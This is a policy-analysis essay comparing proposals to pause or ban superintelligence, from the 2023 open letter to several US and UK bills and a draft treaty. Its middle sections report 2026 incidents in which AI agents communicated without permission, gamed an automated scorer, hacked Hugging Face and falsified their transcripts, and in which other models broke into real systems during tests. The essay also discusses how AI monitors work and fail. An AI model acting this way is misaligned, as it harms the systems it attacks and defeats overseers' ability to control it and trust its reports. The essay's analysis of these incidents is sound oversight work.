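In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and they urged governments to impose a moratorium if companies didn't agree to one quickly. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office.

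The letter gave no way to measure how powerful a system was, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute. If Epoch AI's estimate of that compute is right, Sanders and Casar's bill would stop development at roughly the level the signatories chose, although companies have since built much stronger models.

No leading company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. Voluntary pauses have worked in other fields. In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain recombinant DNA experiments, and researchers did so until attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the next year. But most of those biologists were academics with little money at stake, whereas an AI company that stopped alone risked losing customers to a competitor.

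The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Even if scientists agreed that developers knew how to control such a system, the public could still reject it, and might do so because of what it would do to their jobs or their influence over government. The statement does not specify who would decide when scientists agreed or how much public support was enough, details that a law would have to settle.

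*Superintelligence ban*, an encyclopedia article, traces the idea of a ban to early 21st-century warnings by Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others that self-improving AI could quickly escape human oversight. The idea gained a much larger following through the statement, which more than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon. No government has adopted the prohibition.

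### Two Senate bills

S. 2938, which U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines superintelligence but doesn't ban it. Anyone who developed a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a testing program at the Energy Department and hand over the model's code, training data and parameters on request. A developer that refused could not release the model and would be fined at least $1 million a day.

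The bill gives the energy secretary no power to stop a participating developer from releasing a model that does badly in the tests. The secretary would instead report the results and, within 360 days, recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

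Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the government to gather evidence before legislating. That would have given Congress a much better basis for choosing thresholds and defining dangerous traits, but Congress would have had to wait about a year for the recommendations and then pass another law. The U.S. Senate bill was still in committee in April 2026.

Sanders introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, in the Senate on 25 March 2026, after announcing it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers. A site would count as an AI data center if its owner used it to develop or run AI models at scale. It would also count if it could draw more than 20 megawatts and had liquid cooling or could supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers.

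Existing data centers could keep running, which would leave companies with ample computing capacity to train new models. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and cooling, so a 20-megawatt site can run about 14,000 of them. At 40 percent of their capacity, they would reach the newer bill's threshold of 10^25 operations in three weeks.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that required the government to approve AI products before release, gave workers a share of the economic gains, and set conditions for new data centers, such as not raising consumers' electricity bills. One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. The Sanders and Casar bill would partly meet the first requirement, since the Department would approve advanced systems before public release, but it would do little to meet the other two.

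S. 4214 is also harsher toward other countries. It would forbid exports of chips for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws, which at first would probably include nearly every country, even American allies. The newer bill relies on diplomacy. Roll Call reports that the Department would have to work with the State Department to pursue agreements banning superintelligence.

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, opposed the moratorium before Sanders introduced it. The coalition argued that a moratorium would eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and cost local governments billions in tax revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Congress has not passed the bill.

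The findings in S. 4214, Sanders's March bill, approvingly quote both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement as calls for "reasonable pauses". The prohibition in the 2025 statement would end once scientists and the public were satisfied. According to the published accounts, the ban Sanders announced in September has neither condition.

### A draft treaty and a British bill

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, proposed a much stricter regime in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its researchers argue that the risks might justify slowing or stopping AI progress for decades. They think humanity could probably survive many of those risks, including economic collapse and AI-assisted war, but they worry more about a superintelligence that pursues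 its own goals.

The draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires monitoring of runs above 10^22. Kimi K2, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, is well below the Sanders and Casar threshold but about three times over the agreement's limit. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of capacity would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a group hiding a cluster of that size could not easily break the limit.

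Members would also ban research into more efficient training methods, which the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would encourage. But policing research is harder than counting chips and would face strong free-speech objections in the United States. No government has adopted the draft.

The closest parallel to the bill is British. ControlAI, a London campaign group, wrote the *UK ASI Draft Bill* with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The draft would prohibit the development of superintelligence in the UK, monitor and restrict its precursors, and start work toward an international agreement. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a private member's bill (one that a legislator introduces without the government's backing) with the same main parts. That bill would create crimes punishable by large fines or prison and require the government to seek a global ban.

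The private member's bill covers AI that could seriously damage the country's security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". As reported, this definition doesn't depend on whether the AI is smarter than people, so a court would not have to count the tasks at which it outperforms them. It resembles the part of the American definition that covers the disempowerment of humanity, but sets a much lower threshold, since it requires only damage to one country's security. Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time and the government usually doesn't support them.

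| Proposal | Legal force | Definition of what it restricts | Trigger | Duration | Exit condition | Penalty | International reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | None | Training of AI "more powerful than GPT-4" | Companies agree, or governments step in | At least 6 months | None beyond the time limit | None | All main developers |
| 2025 statement | None | Superintelligence | A government adopts it | Indefinite | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | None | No country specified |
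| S. 2938 | Bill, not passed | Release of untested models above 10^26 operations | Developer refuses to take part in testing | 7 years | Developer joins the program | At least $1 million a day | Models used in US commerce |
| Draft international agreement | Draft treaty | Training above 10^24 operations, and research toward superintelligence | Countries join | Possibly decades | Development can proceed without the main risks | Measures by member countries | Led by the US and China |
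| S. 4214 | Bill, not passed | Building or upgrading AI data centers | Enactment | Indefinite | New laws on AI safety, workers and data centers | No fine or prison term; government can withhold permits | No AI chip exports to countries without similar laws |
| UK private member's bill | Bill, not passed | AI that could defeat human authorities and damage national security | Enactment | No end reported | None reported | Large fines or prison | Duty to seek a global ban |
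| Ban in S. 5493 | Bill, not passed | Superintelligence, or any system with a precursor characteristic | Enactment | Permanent | Repeal by Congress | Up to 20 years in prison; corporate death penalty | Duty to pursue agreements |

### What the sponsors borrowed from S. 2938

Hawley and Blumenthal defined superintelligence as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" three traits. Sanders and Casar used the same words in their September summary. Both definitions also refer to AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", a phrase too long to be shared by coincidence.

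The sponsors later changed "a broad range" to "most", which brought their definition back to the wording of S. 2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, which refers to "most domains or tasks". They also dropped "match", so the performance test in the introduced text, as Stan describes it, is narrower than the one in S. 2938.

The precursor characteristics have a similar history. S. 2938, from Hawley and Blumenthal, would require the Energy Department to report on models' potential as weapons, their "scheming behaviors" and their ability to automate AI development. The Sanders and Casar list includes a version of all three, which their bill would make illegal.

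The new bill is less precise about deception than S. 2938, which defines scheming as behavior "to deceive human designers or operators", for example by hiding what the system can do. That definition excludes a program that bluffs at poker, but the new bill's broader phrase, "deceive humans", may cover it. Restoring the older wording would exclude many such cases.

### Requiring all the traits or only one

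To count as superintelligence under S. 2938, an AI must have all three of these traits:

- it can operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives
- it can match or exceed people across most domains or tasks
- it could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control, posing unprecedented risks to humanity

S. 2938 would not treat an AI system as superintelligence if it had only one of the traits in the bill's definition. That excludes an office agent that can work unattended for a week but has none of the other traits, and a model that outthinks every scientist but can't work unattended or alter itself. Reason reports that under the new bill, a single trait from a list of six is enough for a ban.

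A rule that covers only systems with every listed trait is easier to evade, because a company could build a system with two of the three traits and leave out the last. Hawley and Blumenthal partly closed this loophole with the words "can easily be modified to exhibit", since a company can often make a model autonomous just by connecting it to the right software. If any one of six traits is enough, the company would have to leave out all six. That makes the rule much harder to evade, but it also covers many systems that are far from superintelligent.

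The choice also affects how much testing errors matter. Suppose each test has a 5 percent chance of finding a trait that isn't there, and the errors are independent. A harmless system would fail all three tests about once in 8,000 times (0.05^3), but it would fail at least one of six tests 26 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^6). If each test also has a 5 percent chance of missing a trait that is there, the rule requiring all three would miss a system that had every trait 14 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^3), while the rule requiring any one of six would almost never miss a system that had all six. In practice, the same evaluators would run most of the tests, so the errors would tend to occur together and the gap between the rules would be smaller.

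A government that fears missing one superintelligence more than banning many harmless systems should therefore prefer the rule that requires only one trait, unless false alarms have serious consequences. If a single trait led only to a closer inspection, companies would lose some time and money to false alarms. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a false alarm could lead to a criminal investigation. That is a good reason to treat individual traits as warnings and ban only dangerous combinations.

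### A permanent ban or a conditional one

A legally "permanent" ban has no expiry date, but a later Congress could still repeal it. Repeal would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators could preserve the ban even if most scientists thought superintelligence had become safe. Congress could also repeal it without evidence of safety, perhaps because a rival country seemed to be ahead. The dispute over whether a ban should be permanent or conditional is therefore mainly about who decides to lift it, and on what grounds.

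The alternative Marcus recommended to the sponsors comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre would let companies keep developing narrow tools, along with systems well below the current frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. They could build systems of greater "combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy" only after demonstrating "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they could align, control and oversee those systems. The word "combined" makes his proposal closer to S. 2938 than to the precursor list, since a system strong in only one respect would presumably not need permission.

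Marcus's main argument is that companies would have a reason to fund research on the control problem if solving it could win them permission. Under a permanent ban, the same research would never lead to a product, and some of it would be illegal, because researchers would need to possess systems with precursor characteristics to study them. The incentive works only if companies think they can meet the standard. If they don't, they may find it cheaper to lobby for a lower one.

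Permanent rules can also outlast the reasons for them. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of sonic booms. The rule banned the speed instead of limiting the noise, so quieter aircraft still needed special permission to fly at supersonic speed. In 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the rule. An act of Congress is usually harder to change than an agency's rule.

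The best argument for a permanent ban is that a conditional one gives companies many chances to get an unsafe system approved by mistake. If an authority had a 2 percent chance of wrongly approving each unsafe system, and companies submitted 20 of them, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be 33 percent (1 − 0.98^20). One might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake could keep applying, and would press the authority for approval each time. Congress makes mistakes too, but it would probably vote on repeal much less often.

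Marcus worries that the sponsors' ban would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". Aguirre's system would have the same problem, perhaps a worse one, because officials would have to decide in every case what "high assurance" means. The system also requires an independent authority, and the Department would not qualify because the president could dismiss its secretary at any time.

Governments can also lift a restriction after adopting a review process, without establishing that the restricted activity is safe. In 2014 the Obama administration stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza and some coronaviruses more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health lifted the restriction in 2017, after the health department adopted a new process for reviewing such proposals, although nobody had shown that the experiments were safe in general. A conditional ban on superintelligence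 could end the same way unless Congress specified what developers had to prove.

Aguirre's condition also covers only some of Sanders's concerns. A company could pass a test of alignment, control and oversight and then use its superintelligence to put millions of people out of work. Sanders would presumably also still object to a few billionaires owning it. The 2025 statement addresses this better because it requires public support as well as scientific agreement.

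Congress could write both of those requirements into the ban, using a mechanism from S. 2938. Under that bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. A ban on superintelligence could likewise stay in force until an independent scientific body certified that developers could control such a system and Congress then voted to allow it. To keep 41 senators from blocking the vote, Congress could guarantee a simple-majority vote within a fixed period, as it already does for some resolutions that overturn agency rules. That would protect the public better than Aguirre's wording alone and give companies the incentive that a permanent ban lacks.

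## What case do Sanders and Casar make, and does the evidence support it?

Sanders and Casar argue that AI companies are already losing control of their systems, so Congress should stop them before they build something nobody can control. The evidence that companies lost control of some systems in 2026 is strong, and what OpenAI itself reported is in some ways worse than what the sponsors describe. But the sponsors exaggerate what a study of AI-designed viruses shows about weapons, and they were wrong to say that no company had acted on its promises to stop. Their evidence makes a good case for a pause and binding safety rules, but a much weaker one for a permanent ban.

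### The argument

Sanders (2026) set out most of the case on 10 August in a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He and Casar added to it in their September announcements and in interviews. In outline, it runs:

1. Companies are losing control of the AI systems they have now.
2. More capable systems would be harder to control.
3. Losing control of those systems could be catastrophic.
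4. Companies promised to stop if the danger became too great, and they have not kept their word.
5. The law therefore has to stop them.

Stan reports that on 23 September Sanders compared the companies to a driver racing toward a cliff, who should "hit the brakes" rather than just ease off the gas. In an interview, Sanders said he would "rather be called an alarmist than somebody who fell asleep at the switch" (Shalev, 2026, *Sanders Moves to Ban the AI the Pentagon Buys*). Shalev also quotes Casar, who wanted to ban superintelligence so that the world never reaches "machines that go beyond humans' ability to shut them down".

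### The attack on Hugging Face

The sponsors' main evidence is the July incident at OpenAI. The company was testing how well several models could break into software, and it meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

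The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and spent six days at OpenAI. They had to use AI tools for much of the reading, and they describe those tools as often unreliable, so their figures are approximate. The figures still support the sponsors' statement that over 1,000 agents sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages.

The sponsors are less careful with quotations. The announcement from Bernie Sanders's Senate office lists three "secret messages". The first is one agent's excited reaction to discovering a shared message board, but Wijk and colleagues present those words as part of the agent's private reasoning, which it did not send to anyone. Another quotation, "Sacrifice rational", probably refers to sacrificing a test score rather than a life, because some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to gather information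 for the group.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to four patterns of behavior: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the others.

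The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, although early reports said they were looking for the answers to the test. They had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated.

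### How long OpenAI took to notice

The sponsors say it took OpenAI "nearly two weeks" to discover the breach. That is about right if counted from 8 July, when the agents began organizing, to 20 July, when OpenAI connected them to the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, counts from the attack itself and gives the delay as a week.

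Both figures make OpenAI look better than it should. An agent left the first unauthorized message on 12 May, during an earlier training run. In late May, about eight weeks before OpenAI understood what had happened, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to agents using the message board to move through the company's network, and decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. When a related problem led OpenAI to open a security investigation on 5 July, the people in charge did not know about the board.

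Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any OpenAI data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's own alerts led the company to the intruder.

OpenAI had lost all knowledge of what the agents were doing, but it could still switch them off, and it began doing so on 19 July. That is a serious loss of control, but it differs from the one Casar fears, in which people could not shut the machines down at all.

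Sanders also called the hack "a clear violation of federal law", which is doubtful. The main federal law against hacking applies to a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorization, but an AI agent is not a person, and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. This helps the sponsors' case for new legislation, since a company can apparently cause a break-in on this scale without clearly breaking that law.

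### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Sanders wrote that Anthropic's and Meta's models had "similarly escaped their control". For Anthropic, the comparison is misleading. Between 30 July and 9 September, the company disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, so they did not have to break out of the test environment.

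Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had still behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, unlike at OpenAI.

The Meta case is closer to Sanders's description. Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* describes a model that went onto the internet on its own and hacked another company. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reports that this incident also happened during a test. All three companies have therefore acknowledged break-ins, as the sponsors say, but only the OpenAI case involved hundreds of agents working together and concealing their actions.

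### Has AI created new viruses?

In his August letter, Sanders wrote that AI had created new viruses for the first time, and that in the wrong hands this kind of work could lead to bioweapons that kill tens of millions of people. On 3 September, the sponsors went further and said the viruses demonstrated that AI could be used to develop such weapons.

The study is *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), which the journal *Science* published on 6 August. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria and can't infect people. Doctors hope to use them against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

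The researchers used language models trained on DNA instead of text. A genome is a long string of four chemical letters, so a model can learn to predict the next letter much as a chatbot's model predicts the next word. According to Scientific American, the training data included more than two million bacteriophage genomes. The team's template was ΦX174, a very small virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli* and has about 5,400 letters of DNA. The models produced around 700,000 candidate genomes. The researchers made the DNA for 285 of the most promising, and 16 of these (5.6 percent) produced working viruses, as Schneier (2026) explains in *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code*. Some of the 16 killed *E. coli* more effectively than ΦX174 did.

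Biologists disagree about how new the viruses are. Their sequences are 93.2 to 98.8 percent identical to those of their closest known relatives. Huxiu's *AI设计出了新病毒，世界离“生化危机”还有多远？* (2026), an article from a Chinese business and technology site, treats them as new species. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), eukaryote, who has an academic background in bacteriophages, disagrees and compares the models to a chatbot that has studied many copies of a famous poem, receives its opening line and writes a variation on it. But eukaryote still wants this research to stop before someone does achieve something new.

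The study did not test whether the method would work on a virus that infects people, which is the more important question for weapons. The developers had left the genomes of human pathogens out of the training data. Longer genomes are also much harder to design, according to Huxiu, and the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 letters, more than five times as many as ΦX174's. Turning a sequence into a live virus takes specialist skill and, even for a simple virus, tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

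Someone with those skills and that money already has easier options. Scientists have long been able to build known viruses from scratch, as Zimmer (2026) noted in the *New York Times*, so a terrorist group could try to copy a dangerous natural one. AI could make this worse by helping people evade screening. Companies that sell DNA can check orders against a list of known dangerous sequences, but a newly designed sequence might not match any of them. Most countries don't require companies to do this check.

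So the study supports a warning about where the technology could lead, which is closer to what Sanders wrote in August than to what he and Casar said in September. It also fits their bill poorly, because the bill's pause would not have stopped the training of Evo 2, the model that Huxiu names. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual formula, that took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the bill's threshold. The precursor ban might apply if the model could help someone design a biological weapon. A law that made DNA companies screen their orders and customers would address the danger more directly.

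### The promises to pause

Sanders quotes real promises from all three companies, but each had conditions.

Anthropic's promise comes from its first safety policy, in September 2023, which committed the company to pause or delay new models whenever it could not meet the safety procedures required for their level of danger. It acted on that policy in 2025 when it added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. But in February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that does not firmly commit it to pause regardless of what its competitors do. Sanders quoted the old promise six months later without mentioning the change, although the change is probably the best evidence he could have used.

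Meta said in February 2025 that it would stop developing a model that reached a "critical" level of risk if it could not reduce the danger. Under Meta's definition, a model reaches that level only if it enables a catastrophic attack that nobody could carry out without it. Hacking one company during a test is far below that level, so the incident did not oblige Meta to stop.

OpenAI's promise came closest to taking effect. In April 2025, it said it would halt development of a model with "critical" abilities until it had specified strong enough safeguards. For hacking, "critical" roughly meant that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Sanders seemed to be using the word loosely when he declared on 10 August that AI had reached a critical threshold. But on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that its Astra-class models "may have cyber-critical capabilities",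 and it released Astra eight days later. Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on whether its new safeguards were strong enough, which OpenAI judged for itself.

The sponsors claimed on 3 September that none of the three companies had "taken meaningful steps to back up these words", but this was already untrue of OpenAI. On 18 August it had announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI had also locked away the model most responsible for the attack and moved staff from other work to safety and security.

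In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill during this pause. The company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It now runs frontier training without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

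These pauses cost OpenAI time and money, and they show that a leading company can stop on its own, at least briefly. They also support the sponsors' broader complaint, because OpenAI decided when to stop, what to fix and when to start again, and nobody outside the company had the power to stop it from restarting. The second pause followed a failure much like the one that caused the first. Casar's objection to letting companies rely on their own tolerance for risk is therefore stronger than the claim that companies did nothing.

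Casar also said that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The comparison is fair if he meant needing permission to operate. A food truck normally needs a health permit before it can open, while an American company needs no federal license to release a frontier model. But AI companies have some legal duties, including safety reporting in California.

### Were these only badly designed tests?

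The incidents all happened during tests, and companies often remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. The most reassuring interpretation is therefore that the test setup was the problem, and OpenAI offers some evidence for this. When it later gave its models the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, their tendency to break into the surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI was not running its monitors on the July evaluations, and it estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

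But OpenAI had already tried to repair the setup. After the problems of early July, it removed the access it knew about, rebuilt the affected system and restarted its tests. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, the day the company finished rebuilding. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve, and the September failure suggests they are right.

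A hundredfold improvement is also less reassuring when a company runs very many agents. If each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack, at least one attack is almost certain. Safeguards that reduce each agent's chance to 1 in 100,000 would lower the probability of at least one attack to 18 percent (1 − 0.99999^20,000), but with 200,000 agents it would rise to 86 percent. One agent may be enough to start a large attack, since in July hundreds of agents joined an attack that a few had made possible.

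Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call. Those scales are very different, but the Chernobyl comparison is useful because the reactor exploded during a safety test in 1986, after its operators had switched off some of its protective systems. AI companies also have to test what their models can do as part of development, and accidents can happen during those tests. The model behind most of the July attack was for internal research only, so a law that regulated only public releases would not have covered it.

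### Would more capable systems be harder to control?

There is some direct evidence that they would. OpenAI reports that as its models have become more capable, their ways of cheating have become more complex. This happens because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, including any cheating that the scoring program mistakes for an honest solution. A more capable model can find cheats that the program misses. OpenAI found that one training run had reinforced attempts to look for hidden files and probe the limits of the system, and that unauthorized communication became more common as the run went on.

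In July, some agents also drifted from their assignments and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group, apparently just to pass a test. AI theorists had predicted something like this for years. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources, because resources would help them achieve it.

But the agents were not united behind a plan. They got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop. Some refused to take part after recognizing that the others were hacking real systems, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. This suggests that developers can train models to respect limits, even if they can't yet do it reliably.

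More capable AI can also help the people overseeing it, because companies use AI to monitor other AI. OpenAI says its monitors were very effective when it ran them on records of the incident. But it had improved them using what it learned from its investigation, so they may do worse against new behavior. They also depend partly on reading a model's reasoning, and the July agents were already trying to alter their transcripts.

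This evidence does not show that a superintelligence would escape. The July agents were trying to get a passing grade, and published accounts do not describe them resisting when OpenAI shut them down. The sponsors have to extrapolate from those agents to a system that could disempower humanity. The best argument for doing so is that people can check the work of a system that knows less than they do, but may not recognize a dangerous plan they can't understand. That argument is plausible, but nobody can test it on a superintelligence until one exists.

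One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot". A more capable group of agents might make fewer mistakes and set off no alert, so the next failure could be much further along before anyone noticed.

The most relevant evidence since the bill's introduction comes from Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026). It reports that both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could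 slow releases, and Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The sponsors predicted this pattern, in which the strongest models cause the most concern. This evidence is weaker than the July reports because outsiders can't examine the tests or tell how many employees share these fears. But the people who work on the models know things the public does not, and their employers did not dismiss the problem.

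### Does the danger justify a ban?

Sanders relies heavily on warnings from people in the AI industry. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sanders responded that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger, according to Common Dreams. Several AI company employees later endorsed the bill. In his August letter, Sanders also cited the head of the CIA, who had called AI models "almost like a doomsday device".

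Such statements do not establish how likely a catastrophe is, but the sponsors' argument does not depend on it being likely. Suppose that a pause delayed medical advances and a million people died as a result. The pause would still save more lives than that on average if it reduced the chance of an accident that killed all eight billion people by more than 1 in 8,000. This is the reasoning behind Sanders's remark that he would rather be called an alarmist. It is sound, but nobody knows how much an American law would reduce the risk, particularly if other countries continued development. Sanders accepts that cooperation with China would ultimately be necessary and compares it to Ronald Reagan's arms talks with Mikhail Gorbachev.

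The evidence also concerns today's models and methods of control. It supports a pause until those methods improve, but gives little reason to think they could never improve enough. The scientists from leading AI companies whom Sanders cites in his letter asked for an international "pause button" in case AI advanced faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Their warning would support a conditional ban as well as a permanent one.

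Binding rules could address some of the failures without either kind of ban. A law could require companies to monitor every training run and evaluation, report break-ins within days, and stop when an outside inspector told them to. These rules would have covered what went wrong at OpenAI in May, June and July. They might not be enough for a system that could deceive its monitors, which is the best reason to go further and pause development.

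Sanders also makes an argument for a permanent ban that does not depend on whether companies can control superintelligence. He says the decision to build it belongs to "the American people and people throughout the world", not to a few technology billionaires. Someone could accept this and still think the public might one day choose to build it, which a permanent ban would make harder.

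## Could a ban work if other countries keep building?

An American ban alone could delay superintelligence but not prevent it, because Chinese companies are only months behind the leading American ones and the bill would not bind them. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the companies near the frontier, and inspectors could probably check the largest training runs, but so far the two governments have agreed only to talk.

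### What the bill would do abroad

According to the September summary from Sanders and Casar, the bill would make it US policy to prevent the development of superintelligence "anywhere in the world". The means would be international agreements, coordination with allies, and policies such as export controls. Roll Call reports that the Department would have to work with the State Department to pursue the agreements.

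These provisions would require very little of a president. Courts generally treat a statement of policy in a statute as guidance, and the president decides whether to negotiate with another country and what to offer. Officials could satisfy a duty to "pursue" agreements by holding meetings that produced none. A formal treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, although Congress can approve some international agreements by ordinary legislation.

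The domestic ban does not appear to depend on what other countries do. The conditions Stan reports for ending the pause concern only the Department. The published accounts mention no power to suspend the ban or the pause if a foreign company took the lead.

They also don't explain what would happen if an American company trained a model abroad. Federal criminal laws normally apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. An executive who directed the work from California would still risk prosecution, but a foreign subsidiary with its own managers might not.

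### The race objection

On 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot" and would keep its lead. He also repeated his opposition to what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" the technology. Cappelletti writes that one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions is that China could continue while the United States slows down.

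A better version of Trump's argument is that if the pause lasted three years, Chinese companies could overtake the American ones early on and stay ahead for most of that time. China's government could use their models to find flaws in American software, design weapons and speed up its own research. American diplomats would then be asking China to give up a lead it had gained because Congress imposed the pause.

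Some people who want to prohibit superintelligence accept part of this. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* notes that the Chinese company Alibaba openly aims to build superintelligence, and argues that even stopping American companies worldwide would leave others free to build it.

The precursor ban would put the United States at another disadvantage. Suppose a Chinese company released an open-weight model that was very good at breaking into computers. Criminals abroad could use it against an American bank, but the bank would commit a crime by downloading the same model to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

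Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" is true only if the winner can control it. If nobody can, the country that builds it first will lose along with everyone else. A rough calculation shows why a government that takes this danger seriously might still refuse to stop alone. In this example, winning the race is worth +10 to the United States, losing it −10, a joint halt 0, and a loss of control −100.

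- If China stopped, and building alone carried a 10 percent risk of losing control, building would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. The United States would do better to stop too.
- If China continued with the same 10 percent risk, stopping would be worth 0.9 × (−10) − 0.1 × 100 = −19 to the United States. Racing with an even chance of winning would be worth −100 times the risk of losing control during the race, which is better than −19 unless that risk exceeds 19 percent.

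The scores are arbitrary, and a government that rated a loss of control as far worse than losing the race would be more willing to stop alone. But over a wide range of scores, a fear of catastrophe strong enough to make a joint halt attractive does not justify one side halting alone. The race objection is therefore much stronger against the bill's domestic provisions than against its goal of an international ban.

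### How far ahead is the United States?

Published figures suggest a smaller lead than Trump claimed. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculates that the best open-weight model (one with downloadable parameters), China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a wider gap in cyber ability, which worries security officials most.

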